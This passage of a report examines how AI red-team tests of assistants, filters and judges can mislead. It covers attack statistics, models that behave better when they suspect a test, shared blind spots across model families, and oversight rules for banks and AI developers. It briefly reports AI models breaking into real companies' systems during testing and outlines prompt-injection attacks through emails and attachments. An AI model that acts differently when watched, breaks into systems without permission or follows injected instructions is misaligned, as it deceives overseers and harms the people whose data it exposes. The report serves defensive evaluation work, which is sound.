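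A persistent attacker may also succeed even if only 0.05% of attempts do. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be about 39% (1 − 0.9995^1000). Independence is doubtful, however, because the average may combine a few environments where attacks often work with many where they never do, and because repeating nearly the same attack adds little to the chance of success.

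Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula suggests. In an experiment with an ordinary model as the attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that refining one attack step by step worked more often than the same number of separate tries. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 39%.

### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have disagreed over whether newer Claude models behave better or are only better at recognising tests. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. But if the model behind the furniture company's assistant is more careful when it suspects a test, the company will overestimate how well the assistant resists attacks in ordinary work.

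Financial regulators avoid the same problem with human defenders by not telling them about the test. A company can't be sure of keeping a test secret from a model, because the test material may reveal it. An inbox with only three messages, all from invented suppliers, looks like a test. The company could instead hide its test emails among copies of ordinary correspondence, with dummy customer data that looks real. It could also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its behaviour when they appear and when they don't. A lack of such remarks would be only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. This check may also become less reliable. Monitors meant to catch a misbehaving system typically read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the UK AI Security Institute's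 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help them do so are weakening.

### What 3,000 failed tries can rule out

If the test itself was sound, the company can calculate how high the true success rate could still be. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

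- (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After 3,000 failed tries, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 0.1%, because a rate of one in 1,000 or higher would have produced at least one success in at least 95% of such tests. Lower rates can easily go unnoticed. An attacker who succeeds on 0.05% of tries would have no successes in 22% of such tests.

The limit applies only to the mix of attacks the company ran. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 tries hid the instruction in the body of an email and 30 hid it in an attachment. For attachments alone, the limit is about 9.5%, because only 30 tries tested them. A criminal who learns that attachments work better will use only attachments, so the low limit for the whole mix would not apply to those attacks.

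Repetition weakens the limit in a similar way. If the attacker sent 100 rewordings of each of 30 attacks, and all rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the company has learned roughly as much as it would from 30 tries. Rewording sometimes makes a difference, so the effective number of tries is probably between 30 and 3,000. Tries that the attacker's model refused should not count.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge catches only 90% of them, the limit rises slightly, to 0.11%. If the judge never recognises one kind of success, the test gives no limit for that kind, however many tries the attacker made.

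### Planted faults and old bugs

Tries are hard to count in a network test or a code review, where one agent may spend hours following a single lead. Testers can instead plant faults and see how many the attacker finds. Microsoft tested MDASH this way on a driver with 21 deliberate flaws. The company uses the driver to interview security researchers and has never published it, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Microsoft reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms.

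Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that the company had since confirmed and fixed. The table adds lower limits at 95% confidence, which assume that the flaws are a random sample of their kind.

| Test of MDASH | Flaws found | Lower limit on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with planted flaws | 21 of 21 | 87% |
| Windows log file system, past flaws | 27 of 28 | 84% |
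| Windows networking, past flaws | 7 of 7 | 65% |

A tool that finds all seven flaws in a test could still miss about a third of similar ones. Microsoft points out that these results are retrospective and cover few cases. By themselves, they do not predict that MDASH would find the next 38 bugs in the log file system at the same rate.

The historical test includes only flaws that somebody had already found, and those still undiscovered are probably harder to find. Microsoft also designed MDASH's agents using past vulnerabilities and their patches, and wrote a special tool for proving flaws in the log file system. The historical cases may therefore resemble what the system was built to find. Tests with planted flaws have a related weakness, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about.

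For the furniture company, planted faults would be most useful as a check that the attacker works at all. The company could save the password for a dummy administrator account on the shared drive, leave a test server unpatched and add eight other faults of varying difficulty. If the attacker found none of them, the company should disregard its clean report on everything else, whether the attacker had refused, stopped early or used a broken tool.

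If the attacker found eight of the ten planted faults, the company could estimate that the attacker would miss a single real fault of similar difficulty 20% of the time. It would miss both of two such faults 4% of the time if its chances of finding them were independent. These estimates are probably optimistic for a company that tests often, since it will have already fixed the easier faults after earlier tests. The company should plant faults that a real intruder could not use to cause harm, and remove them after the test.

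### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An assistant that reads a million emails a year may fail in ways that a test with a few thousand emails never reveals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a given bad behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. Two emails that both failed as attacks may have very different chances of working next time. The method extrapolates from the pattern of probabilities among the most dangerous test queries to the much larger number of queries expected in actual use.

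*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar approach to predict whether new queries will include a particularly dangerous one. If the queries are independent draws from the same source, the calculation is:

- P(at least one of n queries has a failure probability above t) = 1 − F(t)^n

F(t) is the share of queries whose failure probability is t or lower. The tester estimates this share from the test set. Suppose one test email in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance of getting the assistant to send out the customer list, so the estimate of F(0.01) is 0.999. Among 1,000 new emails of the same kind, the chance of at least one being that dangerous is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000).

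The researchers tested their forecasts on 7,725 queries, 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the queries to predict the risk from the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups. The result supports forecasts about more queries of the same kind, but not about a new kind of attack.

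*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* likewise depends on past queries being representative of future ones. That is often reasonable for accidents in ordinary use, but much less so for attackers, who look for whatever the test left out. The paper describes deliberate searches for bad queries as another approach, which makes different assumptions about what carries over to real use. A company could use forecasts for accidental failures and adaptive attackers for failures that someone causes on purpose. It could also update its forecasts as real queries arrive, which would help it notice when those queries no longer resemble the test set.

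## Shared errors when attacker, defender and judge use similar models

Two models with similar training may well miss the same things, so an AI attacker may not find the weaknesses that the defence misses. Suppose the furniture company's assistant, the filter that screens its email and the AI attacker that tests them all run on models from one developer. The filter misses instructions hidden in a certain kind of attachment, and the assistant follows them. The company can repair this weakness if the attacker tries such an attachment. Otherwise, the report won't mention the weakness, and it will remain until a criminal finds it.

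Many of the systems described so far use closely related models. In the Canadian laboratory test, a second copy of the attacker's model judged whether each task had succeeded. Amazon's RuleForge uses Claude models both to write detection rules and to judge them. GPT-Red and the models it trained against all come from OpenAI.

### How often both miss

The chance that two systems fail on the same case depends on how often each one fails and on how closely their failures coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as:

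- joint error = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

In a security test, p1 would be the share of weaknesses that the attacker misses and p2 the share that the defence misses. The product p1 × p2 is the share that both would miss by chance alone. If the attacker misses 10% of weaknesses and the defence misses 5%, for example, that share is 0.5%. The correlation r is 0 if the two sets of misses are unrelated, and it rises as they coincide more.

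| Correlation between misses | Weaknesses that both miss | Share of the defence's misses that the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

A moderate correlation of 0.3 makes the joint error about five times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example because the attacker misses twice as many weaknesses as the defence. At the maximum of 0.69, the attacker misses everything the defence misses, so the test finds only attacks that the defence would have stopped.

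Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of models that judged whether fixed claims were true, so applying their work to attacks is an analogy. The formula holds for any two yes-or-no outcomes, but the correlations they measured may not carry over, because both models in their study saw the same sentence, whereas an attacker has to think of the weakness. Nobody has a complete list of a real system's weaknesses, so the misses can't be fully counted.

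The judge can also hide a weakness by failing to recognise an attack that succeeded. The danger again comes from blind spots shared with the defender. A blind spot shared only by the attacker and the judge does the company little extra harm, because the attacker misses the weakness and leaves the judge nothing to assess. This changes if the attacker is trained on the judge's scores, because it then learns to avoid attacks that the judge fails to recognise.

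### Programs that fail together

Engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. To make critical software reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running every version and using the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe that experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

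In Knight and Leveson's original experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When run on a million random inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations. The programmers made the same mistakes because the same parts of the task were hard for all of them.

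Ron and colleagues gave the specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen conditions in the specification. Many of them used the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing those points.

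Voting still cut the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and in a trio the other two usually outvoted it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members shared a mistake. A panel therefore protects well against one unreliable member but does little to catch an error that most members make.

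Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the potential benefit of voting remains when programs' failures are not independent, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

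They also found that failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input the rules permit, where attackers often look for weaknesses. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for an unconventional solution. If a company uses one model with separate instructions for attacking and defending, the attacker and defender will probably not have very different blind spots.

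### Models from different companies

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so buying the attacker from another developer does not rule out shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement beyond chance is natural, because good question writers include tempting wrong answers.

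Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. In the larger set, a shared company raised this agreement by about seven percentage points and a shared architecture by about eight. A buyer who picks two brands can't be sure of getting two different models. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

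Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two good models would otherwise look alike when both are usually right. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

In the programming experiment, by contrast, the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models, perhaps because the stronger models avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models shared. The trend may therefore depend on the task. All these studies used models that are now old, so they don't show whether the newest attackers and defenders share more blind spots than earlier ones did.

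*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro's conclusion that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise is too strong, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias about the events.

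Gorbett and colleagues separated the effect of model family from the effect of accuracy. They tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims, and got each model's verdicts from probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

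The formula shows why the lower correlation reduced the joint error so little. These models often accepted false claims, so about half of the joint error came from chance overlap, which changing the family did not reduce. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether both models came from the same family.

A company with a good attacker and a good defence might gain more from switching its attacker to another model family. If the attacker misses 10% of weaknesses and the defence misses 5%, they would rarely miss the same ones by chance, so correlation produces most of the joint error. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut the share that both miss from about 2.9% to 2.2%, or by nearly a quarter. The gain disappears if the new attacker is weaker and misses about 16% of weaknesses instead of 10%. Panfilov and colleagues found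 that more capable models also make better attackers, so switching to a less capable model for variety has a serious drawback.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that makes the same error as the model it assesses will mark that error as correct. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, with each judge's own answers in place of an answer key. They found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

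Researchers call a judge's bias towards its own output self-preference. Goel and colleagues tested whether this bias extends to other models that resemble the judge. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, which had an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

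All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more closely. Part of this was deserved, since a model that resembles a good judge is probably good itself. But with accuracy controlled for, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Excluding the judge's own model is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

Neither study had models judge attacks. In that role, the equivalent shared error would probably be a judge making the same mistake as the assistant about what counts as confidential. If the assistant reveals the furniture company's supplier discounts because it treats them as harmless, a related judge may do the same and record the attack as failed. This would make the assistant look safer than it is, whereas the false alarms common among automated judges make a system look less safe.

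### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges from different developers might seem to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families on a panel and calculated how many fully independent judges would carry the same information:

- effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise that number above 2.6.

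The judges had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.9. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from different developers.

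The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. The best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two further sets of sentences. Kohli estimates that ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on this material, about twice as many as the models. People had some advantage because the standard was set by other people's answers.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used model judges to check product descriptions for online shops. It found a similar loss of independence, but its panel was more useful, outperforming every individual judge. The 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt.

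If a company has enough human-labelled cases to identify the best judge, using that judge alone may be as good as a panel and will cost less. Without such labels, a panel at least avoids the risk of relying on the worst judge. In either case, a unanimous verdict from several models deserves much less confidence than one from the same number of independent judges.

### Why a related attacker might do better

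There is also a case for choosing an attacker from the same family as the defended model. A related attacker may better predict how the target will interpret a message, and so find the weaknesses that the defence misses. In the formula, r would then be negative, and the joint error would be lower than if the errors were independent.

Attacks tend to carry over between similar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined 380 pairings of 20 open models from three families and compared how each model represented text internally. The more alike two models' representations were, the more likely the same jailbreaks were to work on both. Some pairs of dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, but no pair of very similar models had clearly different ones. An attacker that can practise on a model similar to the furniture company's assistant therefore has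 a good chance of finding attacks that work on the assistant.

When Padmakumar and colleagues trained their small attack model, using the target as the judge generally worked better than using a standard separate model. A judge related to the target can therefore help during training, even though it would be a poor choice for the final assessment.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that the target was better than an outside critic at explaining why an attack had failed, but a separate attacker was better at writing the next attempt. Much of the target's advantage came from information about the run, including its own reasoning. Removing that reasoning lowered the success of later attacks by 6% to 17%. A company can give its logs and, where available, the target's written reasoning to an attacker from any developer, so it may get much of this benefit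 without using related models.

### Few direct tests

The most direct comparison of attackers from different model families is small. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) trained two attackers, one based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Google's Gemma, to hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Against a Gemma-based agent, the Qwen attacker succeeded in 29.3% of cases and the Gemma attacker in 23.8%. The paper concludes that the attacker's ability matters more than whether it belongs to the target's family.

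This is evidence only against a large advantage for related attackers. The two attackers differed in generation as well as family, and the study did not run the Gemma attacker against a Qwen agent. If the Qwen model is the better attacker overall, it could outperform the Gemma attacker against both targets even if being related helps. The test also covered only 141 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and it counted successes without comparing which weaknesses each attacker missed.

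Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, measured how well two fixed sets of attacks carried over to 11 models from five families. The first set succeeded 88% of the time against GPT-4.1 mini, which is related to two of the models used to develop the attacks, but only 21% of the time against Grok 4 and 23% against Kimi K2.5. Gautam and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the families of the models used in development. Their Grok results fit that interpretation poorly. Grok 3 was also used to develop the attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time against it but only 21% of the time against its successor, Grok 4.

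The second set of attacks did not work better against the model family it was developed on. The researchers used a Claude model to develop the attacks against two OpenAI models with strong safety training. The attacks succeeded 41% to 45% of the time against models from three other families, but only 8.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the strength of a model's safety training matters more than its family. They did not test whether an attacker does better against models from its own family, because none of the 11 targets was a Claude model.

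The effect of model family is clearest in defenders. *AgentRedBench* (2026) trained a small detector on injected instructions that two Claude models wrote, then tested it on new attacks.

| Model that wrote the attacks | Attacks | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, as in training | 133 | 99.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 269 | 85.5% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% | 9 |

A company that tested this detector only with attacks by Claude models would expect it to miss fewer than one in 100, but it missed one in seven of the attacks by GPT-5.4 mini. Other differences between the groups of attacks may explain part of the gap. The detector still caught most attacks by unfamiliar models, so it had learned much more than the Claude models' style. A company that trains its filter on its own attacker's output can easily test for such a gap by having models from two or three other developers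 write a few hundred attacks and keeping those attacks out of training.

The direct evidence is thin, and none of these tests measured the correlation between an attacker's misses and a defence's misses. To measure it, researchers would need attackers and defended systems from several model families, matched in ability, and a long list of known weaknesses. They would run every combination and record which weaknesses each side missed. The list must be long because joint misses are rare. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, 100 planted weaknesses would produce an average of 0.5 joint misses if the misses were independent and 2.5 if their correlation were 0.3, a difference that would be hard to detect in one test. With 1,000 weaknesses, the averages would be 5 and 25.

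### What mixing models has achieved

Two of the network and code attackers already mix models. ARTEMIS did much better with supervisors from several developers than with GPT-5 alone, but the mixed version also used a different model for its sub-agents, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Microsoft's MDASH treats disagreement between its models as a reason to look more closely at a suspected flaw. Its benchmark scores cover the whole system, so they do not isolate the benefit of mixing models.

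Disagreement between models is a useful but incomplete warning of error. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, a second model disagreed with about 40% of the mistakes that the more accurate model made on false claims. The two models agreed on the rest, so a system that sends only disagreements to a person would have missed those mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues propose another check that needs no answer key: asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" has made a mistake, and if two models both do this, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their own answers, depending on the material. It can't catch cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

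Gautam and colleagues also used a mixed panel, with judges from three developers and a majority vote. About a third of the successes the panel reported were false when checked against human labels. The original question rewarded answers for engaging with a harmful topic. When the same judges were instead asked whether an answer would help someone do harm, only about 9% of the reported successes were false, so the improvement came from the better question. A misleading question will lead to shared errors even when the judges come from different developers.

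Adding a different attacker can't remove a finding, provided it doesn't take time or money from the others, because a confirmed break-in counts even if every other attacker failed. Mixed panels of judges lack this advantage, since weak judges can outvote a good one. The ten professionals on the university network had few findings in common, which shows how much a second attacker can add when it works differently. The same comparison with AI attackers from different model families would show whether they add as much.

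### Varied opponents in training

OpenAI gave GPT-Red varied opponents to keep its attacks from becoming less varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of variety against a defender that kept learning and one that stayed fixed. After twelve rounds, the attacks scored 0.89 against the learning defender and 0.50 against the fixed one on a measure of how much of their original variety they had kept.

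A learning defender delayed the narrowing in the range of attacks but did not prevent it. The attacker kept moving towards what had already worked because the training rewarded only success, and attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than those that resembled earlier failures. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a companion study, describes one run in which a single type of attack eventually made up 79% of the successes.

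This measured benefit concerns the variety of attacks, not the blind spots of a model family. Wallace and colleagues report, based on reading examples, that GPT-Red's attacks were very diverse. If the OpenAI models it trained against share a weakness that GPT-Red never tries to exploit, training against more of them will not reveal it.

Goel and colleagues provide some indirect support for using a model from a different family. They trained strong models on answers written by weaker ones, in 12 pairings. The strong model improved more when the two made different mistakes, because the weaker model's answers then contained information that the stronger one lacked. A defender might improve more from attacks by a model from a different family for the same reason, though the experiment used ordinary questions and answers.

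### Plain programs and people

The surest way to avoid a model's blind spots when judging an attack is to use a check that doesn't involve a model. If the mail log records that the customer list left the company, the attack succeeded, whichever model ran the assistant. Such checks also have gaps, but of a different kind. In the scope tests by Caldwell and colleagues, adding a model judge to the checking program roughly doubled the number of likely violations found.

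The advantage shrinks if a model writes the checking program. In the programming experiments, models misread the same parts of a specification and failed on the same edge cases, so a check written by the attacker's model may miss the same things the attacker does. A person should at least decide what the check has to detect and test it on an example of each outcome.

Human testers can find attacks that an AI attacker misses, and their benefit is better measured than that of any other remedy. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people broke every scenario that the automated search had failed to break. The contest involved hundreds of people and the search was not specially trained, so a small team working alongside a modern attacker would probably add less. People with similar training also share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so a company gets more from testers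 with different backgrounds than from testers who trained in the same place.

Human reviewers have limited time, so it matters which cases they check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find the claims most likely to be false among those that two models both accepted. Of the tenth it ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The classifier uses the models' internal states, which customers of a commercial model usually can't see, and it worked much less well on types of claim it had not been trained on. More simply, the furniture company can have a person review a random sample of the attacks that every model counted as failures, because a shared error in those cases would otherwise go unnoticed.

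## Who runs the test: independence within and outside the organisation

Even if a company buys its attacker, defences and judge from three different developers, the result can be misleading, because one manager often decides what to test, when to test it, and who sees the report. At the furniture company, that manager is probably the head of IT, who also runs the systems under attack.

### What the owner of a test decides

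The head of IT might leave the warehouse system out of scope because a crash there would stop deliveries. That is a sensible reason, but the most fragile server in the company then goes untested every year. Timing can also bias the result. Nobody wants a test during the Christmas rush, so it takes place in February, when the temporary staff have left and IT has closed their hastily created accounts.

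The owner also chooses the attacker, and a team tends to keep a tool it knows even after its defences have adapted to that tool. When a finding is in doubt, the people who would have to repair the flaw often decide whether it counts. They know best why it might be harmless in practice, but accepting the finding would also mean more work for them.

Choosing which results to pass on can matter most. Suppose the network has a serious flaw, each test has a 30% chance of missing it, and the company runs four independent tests a year. The chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, so if the company shows its customers only its best report, that report will usually be clean. This can happen without anyone lying, because the manager may sincerely regard the other three tests as trial runs.

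Even a developer that publishes a lot makes many such choices. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives the Sol model a score of 1.000 for resisting known injections through connected services, and 0.910 on a stronger set that targets search and function calls. OpenAI published both scores, but an advertisement could quote the first alone and still be truthful. OpenAI also forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% of responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, and concludes that the model still meets its safety bar. That may well be right, but OpenAI set the bar, ran the test and decided that the model had passed.

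### Why companies test themselves anyway

Insiders can see more than outside testers. GPT-Red often receives the probability that the defending model assigned to each piece of text, and MDASH reads Windows source code, access that few companies would give to outsiders. Anthropic searched its own test records and discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

Insiders are also faster. A European bank that has to undergo a threat-led test gets up to six months to settle the scope. Gathering intelligence on likely attackers takes about four weeks, the attack takes at least twelve weeks, and the closing exercise can follow up to ten weeks later. That adds up to about a year. Amazon says its internal loop goes from an attack to a tested detection rule in four hours. The bank's test covers far more, but a company that changes its software every week can't wait a year for results.

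Secrecy is another reason to use internal testers. A report on unrepaired flaws would help an attacker, and each outside tester is one more party who could lose it. The European Commission lists outsiders' access to sensitive information among the risks a bank must assess before a test. It also requires internal testers to have worked for the bank, or for an IT provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months, so that they know the bank.

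These are good reasons to test often from the inside, but weaker reasons to let the same people interpret the results. Financial regulators have gone furthest in separating testing from interpretation.

### How EU rules divide control of a bank's test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, generally at least every three years. The Commission's detailed rules cover systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, and some exchanges, though the authority in charge can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test. The rules follow TIBER-EU, the ECB's older framework for such tests, which firms may still use where it is consistent with the law.

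The firm pays for the test and manages it, but it makes few of the important decisions alone.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| When to begin | The authority notifies the firm | Nobody else |
| Which business functions to test | The firm's control team | The firm's board and the authority |
| Which attackers to imitate | An outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios and the head of the control team picks at least three | The authority |
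| How to attack | The testers | The control team and the authority |
| Changes to the scope or targets during the test | The head of the control team | The authority's test managers |
| When the attack phase ends | The control team, testers and intelligence provider | The authority's test managers |

A firm may use internal testers only if the authority approves. It needs a written policy that covers the testers' possible conflicts of interest, and the team must have a leader and at least two other members. The firm must also disclose its use of internal testers in its first submission, the red team's report and the final summary.

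Under DORA, every third test must use external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal. A firm that tests every three years could therefore go nine years between fully external tests. But the large banks that the ECB supervises directly may use only external testers.

The requirement for an outside intelligence provider matters because whoever describes the likely attackers largely determines which weaknesses the test can reveal. An insider might unconsciously choose attackers the bank has already prepared for. The staff who gather the intelligence must not help defend the bank during the test, and if they work for the same firm as the testers, they must not report to them.

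After the attack phase, the red team has four weeks to write its report. The blue team then writes its own, and within ten weeks of the end of the attack the two teams replay what each did. They also choose topics for the purple team exercise, which can include attacks that the testers were unable to try. The firm then sends the authority a repair plan that gives the root cause of each finding, the staff responsible for the repair, and the risk of leaving it undone.

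This makes it much harder to drop an awkward finding before it is fixed. But the public learns little, because the reports go to the authority and the rules forbid testers to disclose results without authorisation. The system works only if the authority has people who can challenge a bank's choices. The Commission recommends at least two test managers for each test, and asks authorities to consider keeping them out of the ordinary supervision of the same bank during the test.

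### An AI tester built on the bank's own model

Neither the articles nor the recitals of the Commission's regulation mention AI testers, and its requirements describe people. External testers must supply CVs, certificates and at least five references, and their team needs a manager with five years' experience and two members with two years each. A bank can't replace such a team with software, but nothing in the regulation stops the team from using an AI attacker.

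Suppose a bank's external testers use an agent that runs on the same model the bank uses to sort its security alerts. The testers work for a different company, have never defended the bank and report to different managers. They satisfy every rule on conflicts of interest, because those rules cover independence of information and organisation but not of models. Yet the attacker and the defence may well share blind spots because they rely on the same model.

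The authority could deal with this without a new law. Its test managers are supposed to be able to challenge the testers' proposals, and the authority has to approve the attack plan. The test managers could ask which models each side uses and, where those models overlap, request a second attacker built on another model, though they don't have to. A rule requiring only different suppliers would be too crude, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

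### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have no equivalent of DORA for their own models. Several signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which included internal and external red teaming. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the company's best existing model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined to. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if an early search turns up no qualified evaluator. The second exception allows for the shortage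 of such evaluators, but it also means that the shortage weakens the commitment.

Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems without permission.
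2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

On paper, the accord resembles the arrangement for banks, because outsiders report to people above the managers they assess. But it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, and no authority approves the scope of the assessments. Microsoft and Amazon, which built MDASH and ATA, have not signed it.

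The accord had no deadlines until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the six companies have now accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. None of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work, so a company could meet them all before anyone had assessed any of its controls.

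The accord also doesn't say who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm might assess controls it helped the developer design, or accept a scope that leaves out the serious risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the assessor left out. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. So would the auditor who argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, since a developer that can choose any auditor has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one.

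### Outsiders inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

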